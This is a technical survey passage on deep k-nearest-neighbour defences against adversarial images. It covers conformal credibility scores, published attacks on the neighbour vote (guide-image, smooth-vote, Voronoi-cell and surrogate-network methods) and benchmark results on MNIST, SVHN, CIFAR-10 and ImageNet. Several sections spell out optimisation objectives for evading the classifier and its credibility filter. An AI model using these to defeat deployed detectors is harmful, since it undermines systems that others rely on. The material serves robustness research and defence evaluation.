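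The confidence is high because the alternatives to "8" have even less support, but the credibility is low because only one calibration image in fifty had as many dissenting neighbours. An unaltered "3" might have three dissenting neighbours out of 300. If 600 calibration images had at least that many, its credibility would be 0.8. Its confidence would be close to 1, like the altered digit's.

Confidence is nearly useless for detecting attacks here. The runner-up label can have at most half of the 300 votes, so its nonconformity is at least 150. In the example, at most 15 calibration images have scores that high, so the confidence is at least 0.98 for any input. Papernot and McDaniel observed high confidence on a large majority of inputs and focused on credibility.

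The two scores come from conformal prediction, a statistical method. Gammerman and Vovk (2008) explain it in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* with a real example of the same pattern. A classifier trained on 7,291 handwritten digits labelled a "6" as a "4" with 98.93% confidence and 1.43% credibility. They recommend trusting a prediction only if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not low, for instance at least 5%. Low credibility may mean that the digit is written unusually or that the image is not a digit.

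### What the scores guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration images and the new input come independently from the same distribution, though it is enough for them to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The nonconformity of the new input with its true label is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. For any threshold $t$, the probability that the true label has a p-value of $t$ or less is therefore at most $t$.

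Gammerman and Vovk count the new input among the examples when they compute the p-value, which adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator. Deep k-NN's formula leaves out the new input, so it satisfies the guarantee only approximately. The difference is small with 750 calibration points, where the example's credibility would be $16/751 \approx 0.021$ instead of 0.020. The correction also prevents p-values of zero.

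Credibility is the largest p-value, so it is never lower than the p-value of the true label. A defender who rejects every input with credibility of 0.02 or less will therefore reject at most about 2% of ordinary inputs. There is no such limit on the share of adversarial examples that pass the check, because they do not come from the calibration distribution.

In its second form, the guarantee is that the set of all labels with a p-value above 0.01 contains the true label with a probability of about 99% or more. In the example, this set is {8}, which leaves out the true label. That would happen for at most about one in a hundred ordinary digits, but an attacker looks for changes that make it happen, and can do so for every image.

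Later work measured this failure and proposed remedies. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that imperceptible perturbations drastically reduce the share of label sets that contain the true label. The method in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) restores the guarantee for every perturbation up to a stated size by calculating how much the network's output can change and enlarging the label sets accordingly. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) attack the calibration images as well as the test images. They find that the share of sets containing the true label changes steadily with the strength of the calibration attack, so a defender can adjust that strength to cover a range of attacks at test time.

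A comparable guarantee for deep k-NN would need a bound on how many of the 300 neighbours an attacker can replace within the budget. Papernot and McDaniel did not derive such a bound. They relied on experiments and an argument about how adversarial examples pass through a network.

### Why every layer gets a vote

An adversarial image still belongs to its true class, but the network's final scores favour the wrong one. Papernot and McDaniel reasoned that its representation must therefore cross from one class to the other at some layer. The network's output depends only on the last representation, but neighbours from earlier layers can still have the original label. In the example, "3" leads by 55 votes to 15 at the first layer, and "8" leads by 74 to 0 at the last.

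They also argued that the early layers' representations are the hardest for an attacker to change. A small perturbation normally grows through successive layers, so it is still small at the first one, where the features are simple, such as edges and colours. An attacker may have to alter the picture noticeably to get neighbours from the wrong class at that layer.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) provide independent evidence for the second argument in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They altered one image so that its representation at a chosen layer approached that of an unrelated guide image. With an l-infinity perturbation limit of 10/255, 0.66 of the original distance between the two representations remained at the second convolutional layer of Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier, but only 0.12 remained at a layer close to the output. Even with a limit of 25/255, 0.45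 remained at the earlier layer. Representations in networks with random weights also moved less at the early layer, which suggests that the difference comes largely from the architecture.

Their results also show why a vote at one late layer would be a poor defence. In 71 of 100 image pairs, the altered image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours at the layer close to Caffenet's output, so a neighbour check there would have supported the wrong label.

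Deep k-NN's nonconformity score is a plain sum over the layers, which weakens Papernot and McDaniel's argument that an attacker must align the input with training representations at every layer. An attacker can get the prediction they want even if most first-layer neighbours have other labels, as in the invented example. Even if none of the 75 first-layer neighbours were labelled "8", the prediction would still be "8", with a nonconformity of 75, if all the neighbours at the other three layers were labelled "8".

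The credibility of such a prediction depends on how much the neighbours' labels normally disagree for clean calibration images. Papernot and McDaniel counted the different labels among the 75 neighbours and found more at lower layers than at higher ones, even for clean images. Disagreement at the first layer lowers credibility less when clean calibration images often have mixed neighbours there too.

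### Memory and search

The early layers also take the most storage. For a 28 × 28 MNIST image, the first convolutional layer produces 14 × 14 × 64 = 12,544 activations. The next three layers produce 3,200, 128 and 10, for a total of 15,882. At four bytes per activation, storing the activations for all 60,000 training images takes about 3.8 gigabytes before counting the hash tables, roughly 80 times as much as the pixels.

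An exact search would also take much longer than running the network. Comparing one MNIST image with all the stored vectors requires about 950 million multiplications, while running the network requires about 8.6 million. Hashing avoids most of these comparisons, but the defender still needs a separate index for each layer and has to rebuild every index after retraining.

Storage requirements grow quickly with image size. Caffenet's second convolutional layer has 186,624 activations, so storing that layer alone for the 1.28 million ImageNet training images would take nearly a terabyte. Papernot and McDaniel ran one experiment with an ImageNet network, using only its last hidden layer, to explain predictions rather than to resist attacks.

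In that experiment, a standard network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images in the predicted class showed basketball players, seven of them black and three white, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket" and the nearest images showed white tennis players on grass. They concluded that the ball had probably contributed to the first prediction, alongside any bias related to skin colour.

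### Clean and unfamiliar images

The vote barely changed accuracy on clean test images. On MNIST, the plain network scored 99.2% and deep k-NN 99.1%. The figures were 90.6% and 90.9% on SVHN, and 93.4% and 93.6% on GTSRB. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) reimplemented deep k-NN for MNIST with the same $k$ and 75 calibration images per digit. Their version scored 98.83%, compared with 99.24% for its network alone.

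Credibility was much lower on images unlike the training data. Papernot and McDaniel gave the MNIST network printed letters instead of digits, and the SVHN network photographs from CIFAR-10. They also rotated the ordinary test images by 45 degrees. For comparison, they recorded the probability that the network itself assigned to its top label.

| Training data | Test images | Network's mean probability | Mean credibility |
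|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Printed letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

The two measures have different scales, so a lower number is not in itself a better warning. The useful comparison is with clean images, whose credibility averaged 66% in Sitawarin and Wagner's MNIST reimplementation. Values of 6% and 9% are far enough below that to be clear warnings. Clean SVHN images had credibility values spread across the whole range, so averages of 15% and 18% distinguish adversarial images from clean ones less clearly.

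Papernot and McDaniel also searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images where deep k-NN gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. In the examples they show, the official label is wrong or at least debatable. One is a "4" that the dataset lists as a "9".

### Attacks on the plain network

Papernot and McDaniel then generated adversarial examples with three standard attacks: FGSM, BIM, and Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, which has no fixed limit on perturbation size. They gave the same images to the network and to deep k-NN.

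| Dataset | Attack | l-infinity budget | Network's accuracy | Deep k-NN's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | – | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | – | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
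| GTSRB | Carlini–Wagner | – | 3.0% | 74.5% |

All three attacks used the gradient of the plain network and ignored the neighbours. The last column therefore measures how well adversarial examples made for the plain network transfer to deep k-NN. Deep k-NN's robust accuracy could be much lower.

The high scores against Carlini and Wagner's attack are probably due to Papernot and McDaniel running it with $\kappa = 0$, which lets the attack stop as soon as the wrong label takes the lead. The resulting images lie just across the network's decision boundary, and most of their neighbours at the earlier layers still have the right label. Consistent with this, fewer neighbours had labels that matched the network's wrong prediction than under the other attacks. Papernot and McDaniel did not test a larger $\kappa$, which would have pushed the images further into the wrong class.

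BIM was much more effective, and deep k-NN still misclassified at least 82% of the images in every dataset. Papernot and McDaniel suggested that BIM's perturbations contain some real features of the wrong class. This would also explain why BIM's adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for.

Because deep k-NN makes so many wrong predictions, the defence depends on credibility to flag them, and most of the errors did have low credibility. On GTSRB, most adversarial examples scored below 0.5, while the plain network often gave its wrong label a probability above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. Papernot and Frosst (2019) report in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that credibility under BIM was most often around 0.2. In the few cases where credibility exceeded 0.9, deep k-NN had usually recovered the right label.

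Under the conformal guarantee, a credibility cut-off of 0.5 could reject up to about half of all clean images. The usefulness of credibility as a filter depends on both the share of clean images it rejects and the share of adversarial examples it lets through at the same threshold. Papernot and McDaniel plotted accuracy against credibility but did not report both rates at a chosen threshold. Papernot and Frosst wrote that they were claiming only that credibility may help to tell adversarial examples from legitimate inputs, not that the underlying model had become robust.

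### The authors' adaptive attack

Papernot and McDaniel also tested deep k-NN against an attacker who knows about the neighbours and has the training set. They adapted the guide-image method of Sabour and colleagues. For each test image $x$, the attacker picks as a guide $x_g$ the image of another class whose first-layer representation is closest to that of $x$. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|f_1(x+\delta) - f_1(x_g)\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

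The attack targets the first layer because every later layer computes its output from the first. If the altered image matches the guide there, it should also match at every later layer. The neighbours at all layers should then support the guide's label, and credibility would be high.

The attack changed deep k-NN's prediction for 19.6% of MNIST images at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, and for 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel argued that the successful images were no longer fair tests, because the attack had changed what the pictures showed. In the examples they printed, the altered digits were either ambiguous or had visibly turned into the digit that deep k-NN predicted. They blamed the l-infinity budget for allowing such changes, and proposed defining the permitted changes by human perception instead. The problem is smaller in malware detection, because running an altered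 program in a virtual machine can show whether it is still malicious.

The objection is partly valid for SVHN, because the attack's budget of 0.1 is close to 0.110, the smallest distance Yang and colleagues measured between SVHN test and training images of different classes. But few pairs of images are that close. The deep k-NN authors judged ambiguity themselves from a grid of examples and did not ask other people to label the images, so the share of the 70% that was truly ambiguous is unknown. They also did not report results for the attack at a smaller budget, such as the 0.05 they had used for FGSM and BIM on the same dataset.

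The adaptive attack's low success rate on MNIST is weak evidence of robustness. BIM, which ignores the neighbours, had already made deep k-NN misclassify 83.2% of MNIST images at the smaller budget of 0.25, and on SVHN deep k-NN had an error rate of 82.1% under BIM at half the adaptive attack's budget. An attack designed for a defence should do at least as well as one that was not, so the adaptive attack was clearly far from the strongest available. It may have produced higher credibility than BIM, which was its purpose, but Papernot and McDaniel gave no credibility figures for its images.

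The attack is weak partly because it tries to match a single image at the layer whose representation is hardest to change, although a wrong prediction only requires enough votes in total, from any layers and any training images. Sabour and colleagues had also reported that the method often failed on low-resolution images and handwritten characters unless they allowed perturbations so large that traces of the guide image became visible. The ambiguous digits may therefore reflect the weakness of the attack as much as the strength of the defence.

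A more direct attack would optimise the votes themselves, as Sitawarin and Wagner did a year later with a smooth approximation of the count.

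## Gradient attacks on deep k-NN

FGSM and PGD cannot attack a vote among neighbours directly, because it gives them no useful gradient. Let $d_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to stored point $i$, and $\eta(x)$ the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest stored point. The number of votes for label $j$ is

$$V_j(x) = \sum_{i:\,y_i=j} \mathbf{1}\big[d_i(x) \le \eta(x)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient of $V_j$ is zero almost everywhere, because the count changes only when one stored point displaces another from the $k$ nearest.

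A zero gradient is not evidence of robustness. Suppose a 1-NN classifier has stored a "cat" at 0 and a "dog" at 1 on a line. It labels an input at 0.49 "cat", and the gradient there is zero, but moving the input to 0.51 changes the label to "dog". *Random Voronoi Networks* (2026) shows that k-NN can be written exactly as a three-layer neural network. The first layer compares pairs of stored points, the second combines the comparisons to find the $k$ nearest, and the third averages their labels. The network's hard thresholds remove the gradient, but an attacker can replace them with smooth functions.

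### A smooth count of votes

Sitawarin and Wagner built their 2019 attack on such a replacement. The attacker picks the wrong class whose average training image is closest to the input and takes $m$ training images from that class as guide samples. For deep k-NN, Sitawarin and Wagner used the 75 images whose first-layer representations were closest to the input's.

A guide sample gets a vote at layer $\lambda$ if it is at least as close to the input's representation as the 75th neighbour is. Finding that neighbour again at every step would be slow, so they used a constant threshold $\eta_\lambda$, the average distance from a training point to its $k$-th neighbour. They then replaced the sudden step at the threshold with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

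$$\sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha u}}$$

With $u$ as the distance minus the threshold, $\sigma(u)$ is close to 0 for a guide sample well inside the threshold and close to 1 for one well outside. Summing over guide samples and layers gives a quantity that the attacker can reduce by gradient descent:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i)-f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|_2-\eta_\lambda\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

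The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a guide sample of the wrong class and −1 for one of the right class. All guide samples in these experiments came from the wrong class, so the sum is roughly the number of votes they still lack.

The slope of the sigmoid determines which guide samples influence the next step. With $\alpha=4$, the value used in the experiments, the slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.42 half a unit away and 0.07 one unit away. The attack therefore works mainly on samples that are about to gain or lose a vote. Deep k-NN scales representations to length one, so no two are more than 2 apart and the slope rarely vanishes.

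This objective can collect votes from any of the 75 guide samples at any layer, whereas Papernot and McDaniel's attack uses a single guide image.

### Results on MNIST in 2019

Sitawarin and Wagner compared their attack with Papernot and McDaniel's guide-image attack on 9,250 MNIST test images. They also included a crude "mean attack", which moves the image in a straight line towards the average image of the nearest wrong class until the label changes. The last two columns of the table are averages over successful adversarial examples, except in the first row.

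| Attack on deep k-NN | Limit on the change | Accuracy left | Mean l2 change | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83% | – | 0.66 |
| Mean attack | None | 13.13% | 4.41 | 0.02 |
| Guide image | l2 penalty | 16.02% | 3.46 | 0.02 |
| Guide image | l2 of about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Guide image | l-infinity 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Smooth vote | l2 penalty | 0.00% | 2.16 | 0.05 |
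| Smooth vote | l2 of about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| Smooth vote | l-infinity 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |

At an l-infinity budget of 0.2, deep k-NN kept 88.91% accuracy under the older attack but only 17.44% under the smooth-vote attack. At 0.3, where Papernot and McDaniel's own attack had failed on most images, the smooth-vote attack reduced accuracy to zero.

In one example, the attack caused a "6" to be classified as a "5". Most of the digit's first-layer neighbours still had the right label, but nearly all its last-layer neighbours had the wrong one, which was enough to give the wrong label the most votes.

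The attack was far from optimal. Sitawarin and Wagner put little effort into tuning it, and ordinary BIM did about as well at a budget of 0.25. Some of the l2 successes are also debatable, because the attack sometimes altered a stroke that distinguishes one digit from another, for example by closing the top of a "4". The l-infinity changes usually spread over the whole image without altering its meaning. In a workshop talk about the attack, *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) still saw some hope for the defence, because fooling it took larger perturbations than fooling other algorithms without special training.

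The same attack was much less effective in l-infinity against plain k-NN, which compared pixels directly. At a budget of 0.2, it reduced accuracy only from 95.74% to 85.14%. In l2, it reduced accuracy to 9.89%, but the average perturbation was 6.57, about three times that for deep k-NN. Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that an l-infinity limit is poorly suited to a classifier based on pixel distances. Their later work showed that the weakness of the search was also a cause.

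### The 2020 improvements

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, revised the attack to look for the smallest l2 change:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\Big\{w_i\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i)-f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|_2^2-\eta_\lambda^2\big)+\Delta,\;0\Big\} + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The maximum with zero is the ReLU function, which replaces the sigmoid. With unscaled Euclidean distances, the exponential in the sigmoid can overflow or underflow, and the sigmoid's slope shrinks quickly, to only about 0.00002 three units from the threshold. The ReLU term keeps a nonzero slope for a distant guide sample and drops to zero once the sample is on the desired side of the threshold, so the optimiser can then shrink the perturbation. The constant $\Delta$, for example 0.00001, prevents exact ties.

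Sitawarin and Wagner's new attack also recalculates the thresholds and guide samples every few dozen steps, rather than keeping them fixed. As the attack changes the image, the distance to its $k$-th neighbour changes, and training points of the right class that were irrelevant at the start may come close enough to vote.

Half of the guide samples now come from the right class, with $w_i=-1$, so the attack pushes them out of the neighbourhood. With $k=5$, for example, the attack can use six guide samples. If it gets three wrong-class samples inside the current threshold, they have three of the five votes and the prediction is wrong.

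The last major change is to the starting point. Descent from the original image can get stuck before it reaches any adversarial example, which Sitawarin and Wagner regard as a mild case of gradient masking. They therefore repeat the attack from several nearby training images that the model assigns to a wrong class. In each run, they try to move the starting image towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The attack saves the smallest successful change it finds.

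The improvement was tested on a task where the smallest adversarial perturbation can be computed exactly, telling threes from fives with 1-NN on MNIST pixels. That perturbation averaged 2.48. The 2019 attack needed 3.43 and the new one 2.75, so even the new attack overestimated robustness by about 11%. The new attack took about five minutes, compared with 30 hours for the exact method.

Deep k-NN has no exact answer to compare attack results with. Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the first 100 MNIST test images that each model classified correctly and measured the average l2 change needed to cause a misclassification.

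| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack | Mean l2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.78% | Carlini–Wagner | 1.40 |
| Deep k-NN on the plain network | 98.77% | Smooth vote, 2019 | 1.99 |
| Deep k-NN on the plain network | 98.77% | Smooth vote, 2020 | 1.75 |
| k-NN on pixels, $k=5$ | 96.71% | Smooth vote, 2019 | 3.32 |
| k-NN on pixels, $k=5$ | 96.71% | Smooth vote, 2020 | 2.19 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47% | Carlini–Wagner | 2.83 |

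Deep k-NN needed a perturbation about 26% larger than the plain network did, with almost the same clean accuracy. Part of this gain may come from the difference in attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack follows the exact gradient of a network, while the attack on deep k-NN follows an approximation to a vote and is more likely to find a larger perturbation than necessary. A better search could reduce deep k-NN's figure of 1.75 further. The adversarially trained network needed a perturbation 61% larger than deep k-NN did, and it also beat all the other neighbour-based variants in the study. Small differences in the table mean little with only 100 images per model, but the 61% gap is substantial. However, the adversarially trained network had the advantage of being tested in the l2 norm, which it had been trained for.

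The table also shows that plain k-NN on pixels was harder to fool than deep k-NN. MNIST digits suit pixel distances unusually well, and the network adds stretching that the attacker can exploit. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) extended this comparison to 135 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Averaged over several attacks, 1-NN on pixels had higher robust accuracy than TRADES, a version of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

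Hagai and Weiss found that 1-NN beat almost all of 69 published robust models when the perturbations differed from those used in training. In one case, they replaced an l-infinity budget of 8/255 with the smallest l2 budget that contains it. On CIFAR-10 the new budget is 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5, though they describe the difference as slight. Two-class problems also favour 1-NN, because its main weakness on photographs is low clean accuracy when there are many classes.

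### Exact attacks through Voronoi cells

For plain k-NN, an attacker does not have to approximate the vote. The order-$k$ Voronoi cell, which contains all inputs with the same $k$ nearest stored points, extends the flat-sided cells of 1-NN to larger votes. Yang and colleagues point out that $k(n-k)$ linear inequalities describe such a cell, one for each pair of a neighbour and a non-neighbour. Checking every cell takes too long when $k$ is larger than 1. With 2,000 training images and $k=3$, there are about 1.3 billion possible sets of neighbours, each with 5,991 inequalities.

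Sitawarin and colleagues search the cells in order of distance from the input. They start in the cell that contains the input and compute the distance to each of its walls. They cross the nearest wall, which replaces exactly one of the $k$ neighbours, and add the new cell's walls to a list sorted by distance. They then repeat the step with the nearest wall on the list. The first wall that leads to a wrong prediction gives the smallest possible perturbation, because the search has already covered everything closer. If they stop early, the distance to the last wall crossed is still a proven lower bound on the perturbation an attack needs.

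Finding all the walls of a cell takes too long in high dimensions, so Sitawarin and colleagues proposed a faster version for larger $k$ that considers only walls between nearby training points. This version loses both guarantees. On average over seven datasets, their search found perturbations 11% smaller than the best earlier attack for $k=3$, 8% smaller for $k=5$ and 4% smaller for $k=7$.

The improvement was greatest where classes overlapped, because a small cell with the wrong label may then lie very close to the input, and a gradient attack can miss it. On a two-class task from Fashion-MNIST, the 2020 gradient attack was only 3% worse at $k=3$ and slightly better at $k=7$. The gradient attack was also much faster, and Sitawarin and colleagues used its result to start their own search.

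These methods do not work for deep representations. The cells still have flat sides in the latent space, but the attacker controls pixels, which the network maps to that space nonlinearly. The images whose representations fall in a given cell generally do not form a convex region, so a standard solver cannot find the closest one. The closest point of the cell in latent space may not correspond to any image.

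A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so an exact search could in principle check each piece in turn. Sitawarin and colleagues note that earlier exact searches handled networks with at most 70 ReLU units. The three convolutional layers of deep k-NN's MNIST network produce 15,872 activations. With $k=75$ and 60,000 training images, each layer has about $10^{249}$ possible sets of neighbours. Evaluations of deep k-NN therefore depend on approximate attacks.

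### A learned stand-in for the vote

Another way to get a gradient is to train a small network that imitates the vote. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, attached a single fully connected layer to one of the classifier's own layers. They trained it to output the shares $p$ of the neighbours' votes for each class. If $q$ is the layer's output, the main training loss is

$$\sum_x \sum_j p_j(x)\,\log\frac{p_j(x)}{q_j(x)}$$

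which is zero when the two sets of shares agree. Training only on the winning label would have made the new layer behave like the network's own classifier, while the shares also tell the attacker how narrow the majority is. Li and colleagues then ran FGSM and BIM through this layer and gave the resulting images to the real deep k-NN.

With the original perturbation budgets, the stand-in reduced deep k-NN's accuracy under BIM from 16.8% to 6.0% on MNIST, from 17.9% to 10.2% on SVHN and from 16.3% to 12.9% on Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, however, ordinary BIM was slightly more effective than the stand-in against k-NN on a single layer's representation. The MNIST results are not directly comparable with Sitawarin and Wagner's 17.44%, because their budget was 0.2 and BIM's was 0.25.

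*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same idea to attack systems that flag unusual parts of an image by their distance from stored examples in the latent space of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. The attack trains a small probe to predict that distance, then uses the probe's gradient to alter the pixels.

### Credibility under attack

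Even if an attacker can always change deep k-NN's prediction, the defence has some value when the wrong answers come with low credibility. In the 2019 tests, about 55% of clean MNIST images had credibility above 0.9, while most adversarial examples scored below 0.1.

Rejecting every input with credibility below 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%, a loss within the limit set by the conformal guarantee. The threshold still let through 28% of the adversarial examples at an l-infinity budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. Since the attack changed about 83% of predictions at 0.2 and all of them at 0.3, roughly 23% and 43% of all test images were both misclassified and accepted. Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed the attack to raise credibility. They still considered credibility a more robust warning than the network's output probability.

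In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner made a first attempt to raise the credibility of adversarial images. They kept the same objective but saved an altered image only if a large share of its neighbours came from the wrong class. The average l2 change rose from 1.75 to 3.39 when at least about 98% of the neighbours had to come from that class, and to 4.03 when all of them did. The changes were clearly visible and contained features of the wrong digit, so they concluded that credibility might be a good filter for l2 attacks on MNIST, but noted that a better attack could overturn this conclusion.

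When 98% of the neighbours agreed with the prediction, its credibility was only 0.275. Six of the 300 neighbours disagreed, and fewer than three in ten calibration images have at least six that disagree. The neighbours of clean digits agree so consistently that an attacker has to make nearly all the neighbours support the wrong label to get high credibility, including those at the first layer, where the representation is hardest to change.

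However, these visible changes do not prove that every high-credibility attack must be visible. The 2019 l-infinity attack at 0.2 made changes with an average l2 length of 3.48, slightly longer than 3.39, but they usually did not alter the digit's meaning. An l2 attack tends to concentrate the same total change on a few strokes.

Li and colleagues also report an average credibility of 0.46 for their adversarial examples at an average l2 change of 3.0. Individual images did not have to reach that credibility, but the result suggests that the 2020 figure of 3.39 overstates the change needed for high credibility. In their test, a credibility threshold of 0.5 rejected 71% of one set of adversarial examples and 48% of clean images.

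A stronger test would minimise the nonconformity score itself. For each wrong label $j$, the attacker would solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; \alpha(x+\delta,\, j) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

using a smooth approximation of the count. This differs from the 2020 attack in what it rewards. That attack pushes away neighbours of the true class, but for credibility a neighbour of any third class does just as much damage to the attacker. It also picks all its guide samples by their first-layer distance, although the images that are easiest to approach at the first layer may be poor guides at the fourth. A credibility attack could choose them separately for each layer and give more weight to the layers where most votes are still missing. The result to report would be the share of images that are both misclassified and above the credibility threshold, together with the share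 of clean images that the threshold rejects.

### Evaluations since 2025

Researchers still use deep k-NN as a baseline, but mostly against attacks that ignore the neighbours. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) tested it as a detector on CIFAR-10, a set of mammal photographs and six ImageNet classes, with three network architectures. The F1 score combines the share of flagged images that are adversarial with the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. At a budget of 8/255, deep k-NN's F1 score averaged 72.8 out of 100 against FGSM, 86.4 against PGD and 78.7 against AutoAttack, a standard test from 2020 that runs a fixed set of four attacks.

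These F1 scores are less impressive than they look. If half the test images are adversarial, a detector that flags every image scores 66.7, and many of the weakest scores in the comparison are almost exactly that. Mizrahi and colleagues also chose the best-scoring threshold separately for each attack, dataset and network, which a defender cannot do without knowing the attack. They describe no attack aimed at the vote or at credibility.

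Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) applied deep k-NN to choosing radio beams in *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems*. In this setting, a jammer might feed a base station false signal measurements. They report up to 8.5 times better robustness in detecting outliers than when using the network's own probabilities. They generated adversarial inputs only with one-step FGSM. They also describe nearest-neighbour search in representations as a certified defence, but deep k-NN is not certified.

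The computation the method requires may discourage harder tests on larger models. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) notes that the activations of modern networks easily exceed a million dimensions, which makes direct distance comparisons impractical. There appears to be no published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 with attacks optimised against deep k-NN's vote or credibility, so the best direct evidence is still work from 2019 and 2020, mostly on MNIST.

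## Later classifiers that vote among neighbours

The classifiers that followed deep k-NN change which layers vote, which points the defender stores, or how the network learns its representations. Most showed large gains in robustness in their original evaluations, but much of the gain disappeared under stronger attacks. A few related classifiers instead have a certified radius within which no attack can change the prediction, though this radius is usually small.

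### A vote at one layer

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, took the vote at a single layer, with $k=75$ and Euclidean distance. They compared several ways of training the network, then froze it and used it only to produce representations. One way was to train it as an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input and needs no labels. The last two columns give the average l2 change that an attack needed.

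| Representation | Clean accuracy with the vote | Network alone | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, raw pixels | 94.57% | – | 3.14 |
| MNIST, autoencoder | 95.09% | – | 3.07 |
| MNIST, normal training | 98.70% | 1.47 | 2.11 |
| MNIST, l2 adversarial training | 97.26% | 2.91 | 3.04 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 93.01% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 adversarial training | 79.45% | 1.24 | 2.30 |

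The headline results were 3.07 on MNIST and 2.30 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result came from the autoencoder, which had no adversarial training and was slightly easier to fool than a vote on raw pixels. The adversarially trained network came within 1% of that result and was two points more accurate on clean digits. On CIFAR-10, the vote nearly doubled the perturbation needed to fool the adversarially trained network, but it made the normally trained one easier to fool.

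Sitawarin and Wagner also measured how much each network stretches a very small change to the input in the worst direction. The average factor was 26.2 for the normally trained MNIST network, 1.8 for the adversarially trained one and 1.5 for the autoencoder. A low factor did not by itself make the vote robust. A variational autoencoder, which learns a random code for each image, had a factor of only 2.1, but an average change of 2.09 was enough to fool the vote on its representations.

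The last two columns compare results from two different attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the figures for the networks alone, and a simplified version of the 2019 gradient attack produced those for the votes. One network, trained on l-infinity adversarial examples, at first seemed very robust. Sitawarin and Wagner suspected gradient masking, so they tried a slower attack that uses only the predicted labels. This attack needed an average change of only about 2.0. It did no better than the gradient attack on the autoencoder or the l2-trained network.

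### Searching billions of photographs

If an adversarial perturbation pushes an image away from the surface where natural photographs lie, a defender could replace the image with the closest real photographs. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, with databases of up to 50 billion images. They computed a late-layer representation of the input, found its 50 nearest neighbours, and averaged the network's predictions for those neighbours. The stored photographs need no labels because the network classifies them in advance.

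Some neighbours show nothing that belongs to an ImageNet class, and the network's predictions for them are spread over many labels. The best weighting scheme gave such neighbours little influence. If $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are a neighbour's class probabilities in descending order, its weight is

$$w = \sum_{m=2}^{21}(s_1 - s_m)^3$$

In the main experiments, the attacker ran ten steps of PGD against an ordinary network and did not know about the search. That network was the defender's own in the "grey-box" setting and a smaller one in the "black-box" setting. The perturbation budget was 6% of the image's l2 norm. For an image with a typical pixel value of 0.5, this allows a typical change of 0.03 per value, or about 8/255.

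| Database | Clean | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet training set, 1.28 million | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| Flickr photographs, 100 million | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| Images with relevant hashtags, 1 billion | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| Random social media images, 50 billion | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

Accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points each time a database doubled in size. The database of 50 billion images still did worse than the one with a billion selected images, partly because its size forced Dubey and colleagues to use more heavily compressed representations. In many of the remaining errors, the classifier confused similar classes, such as two breeds of retriever. An attacker who wants a forbidden image to pass as harmless would need a larger change of label than that.

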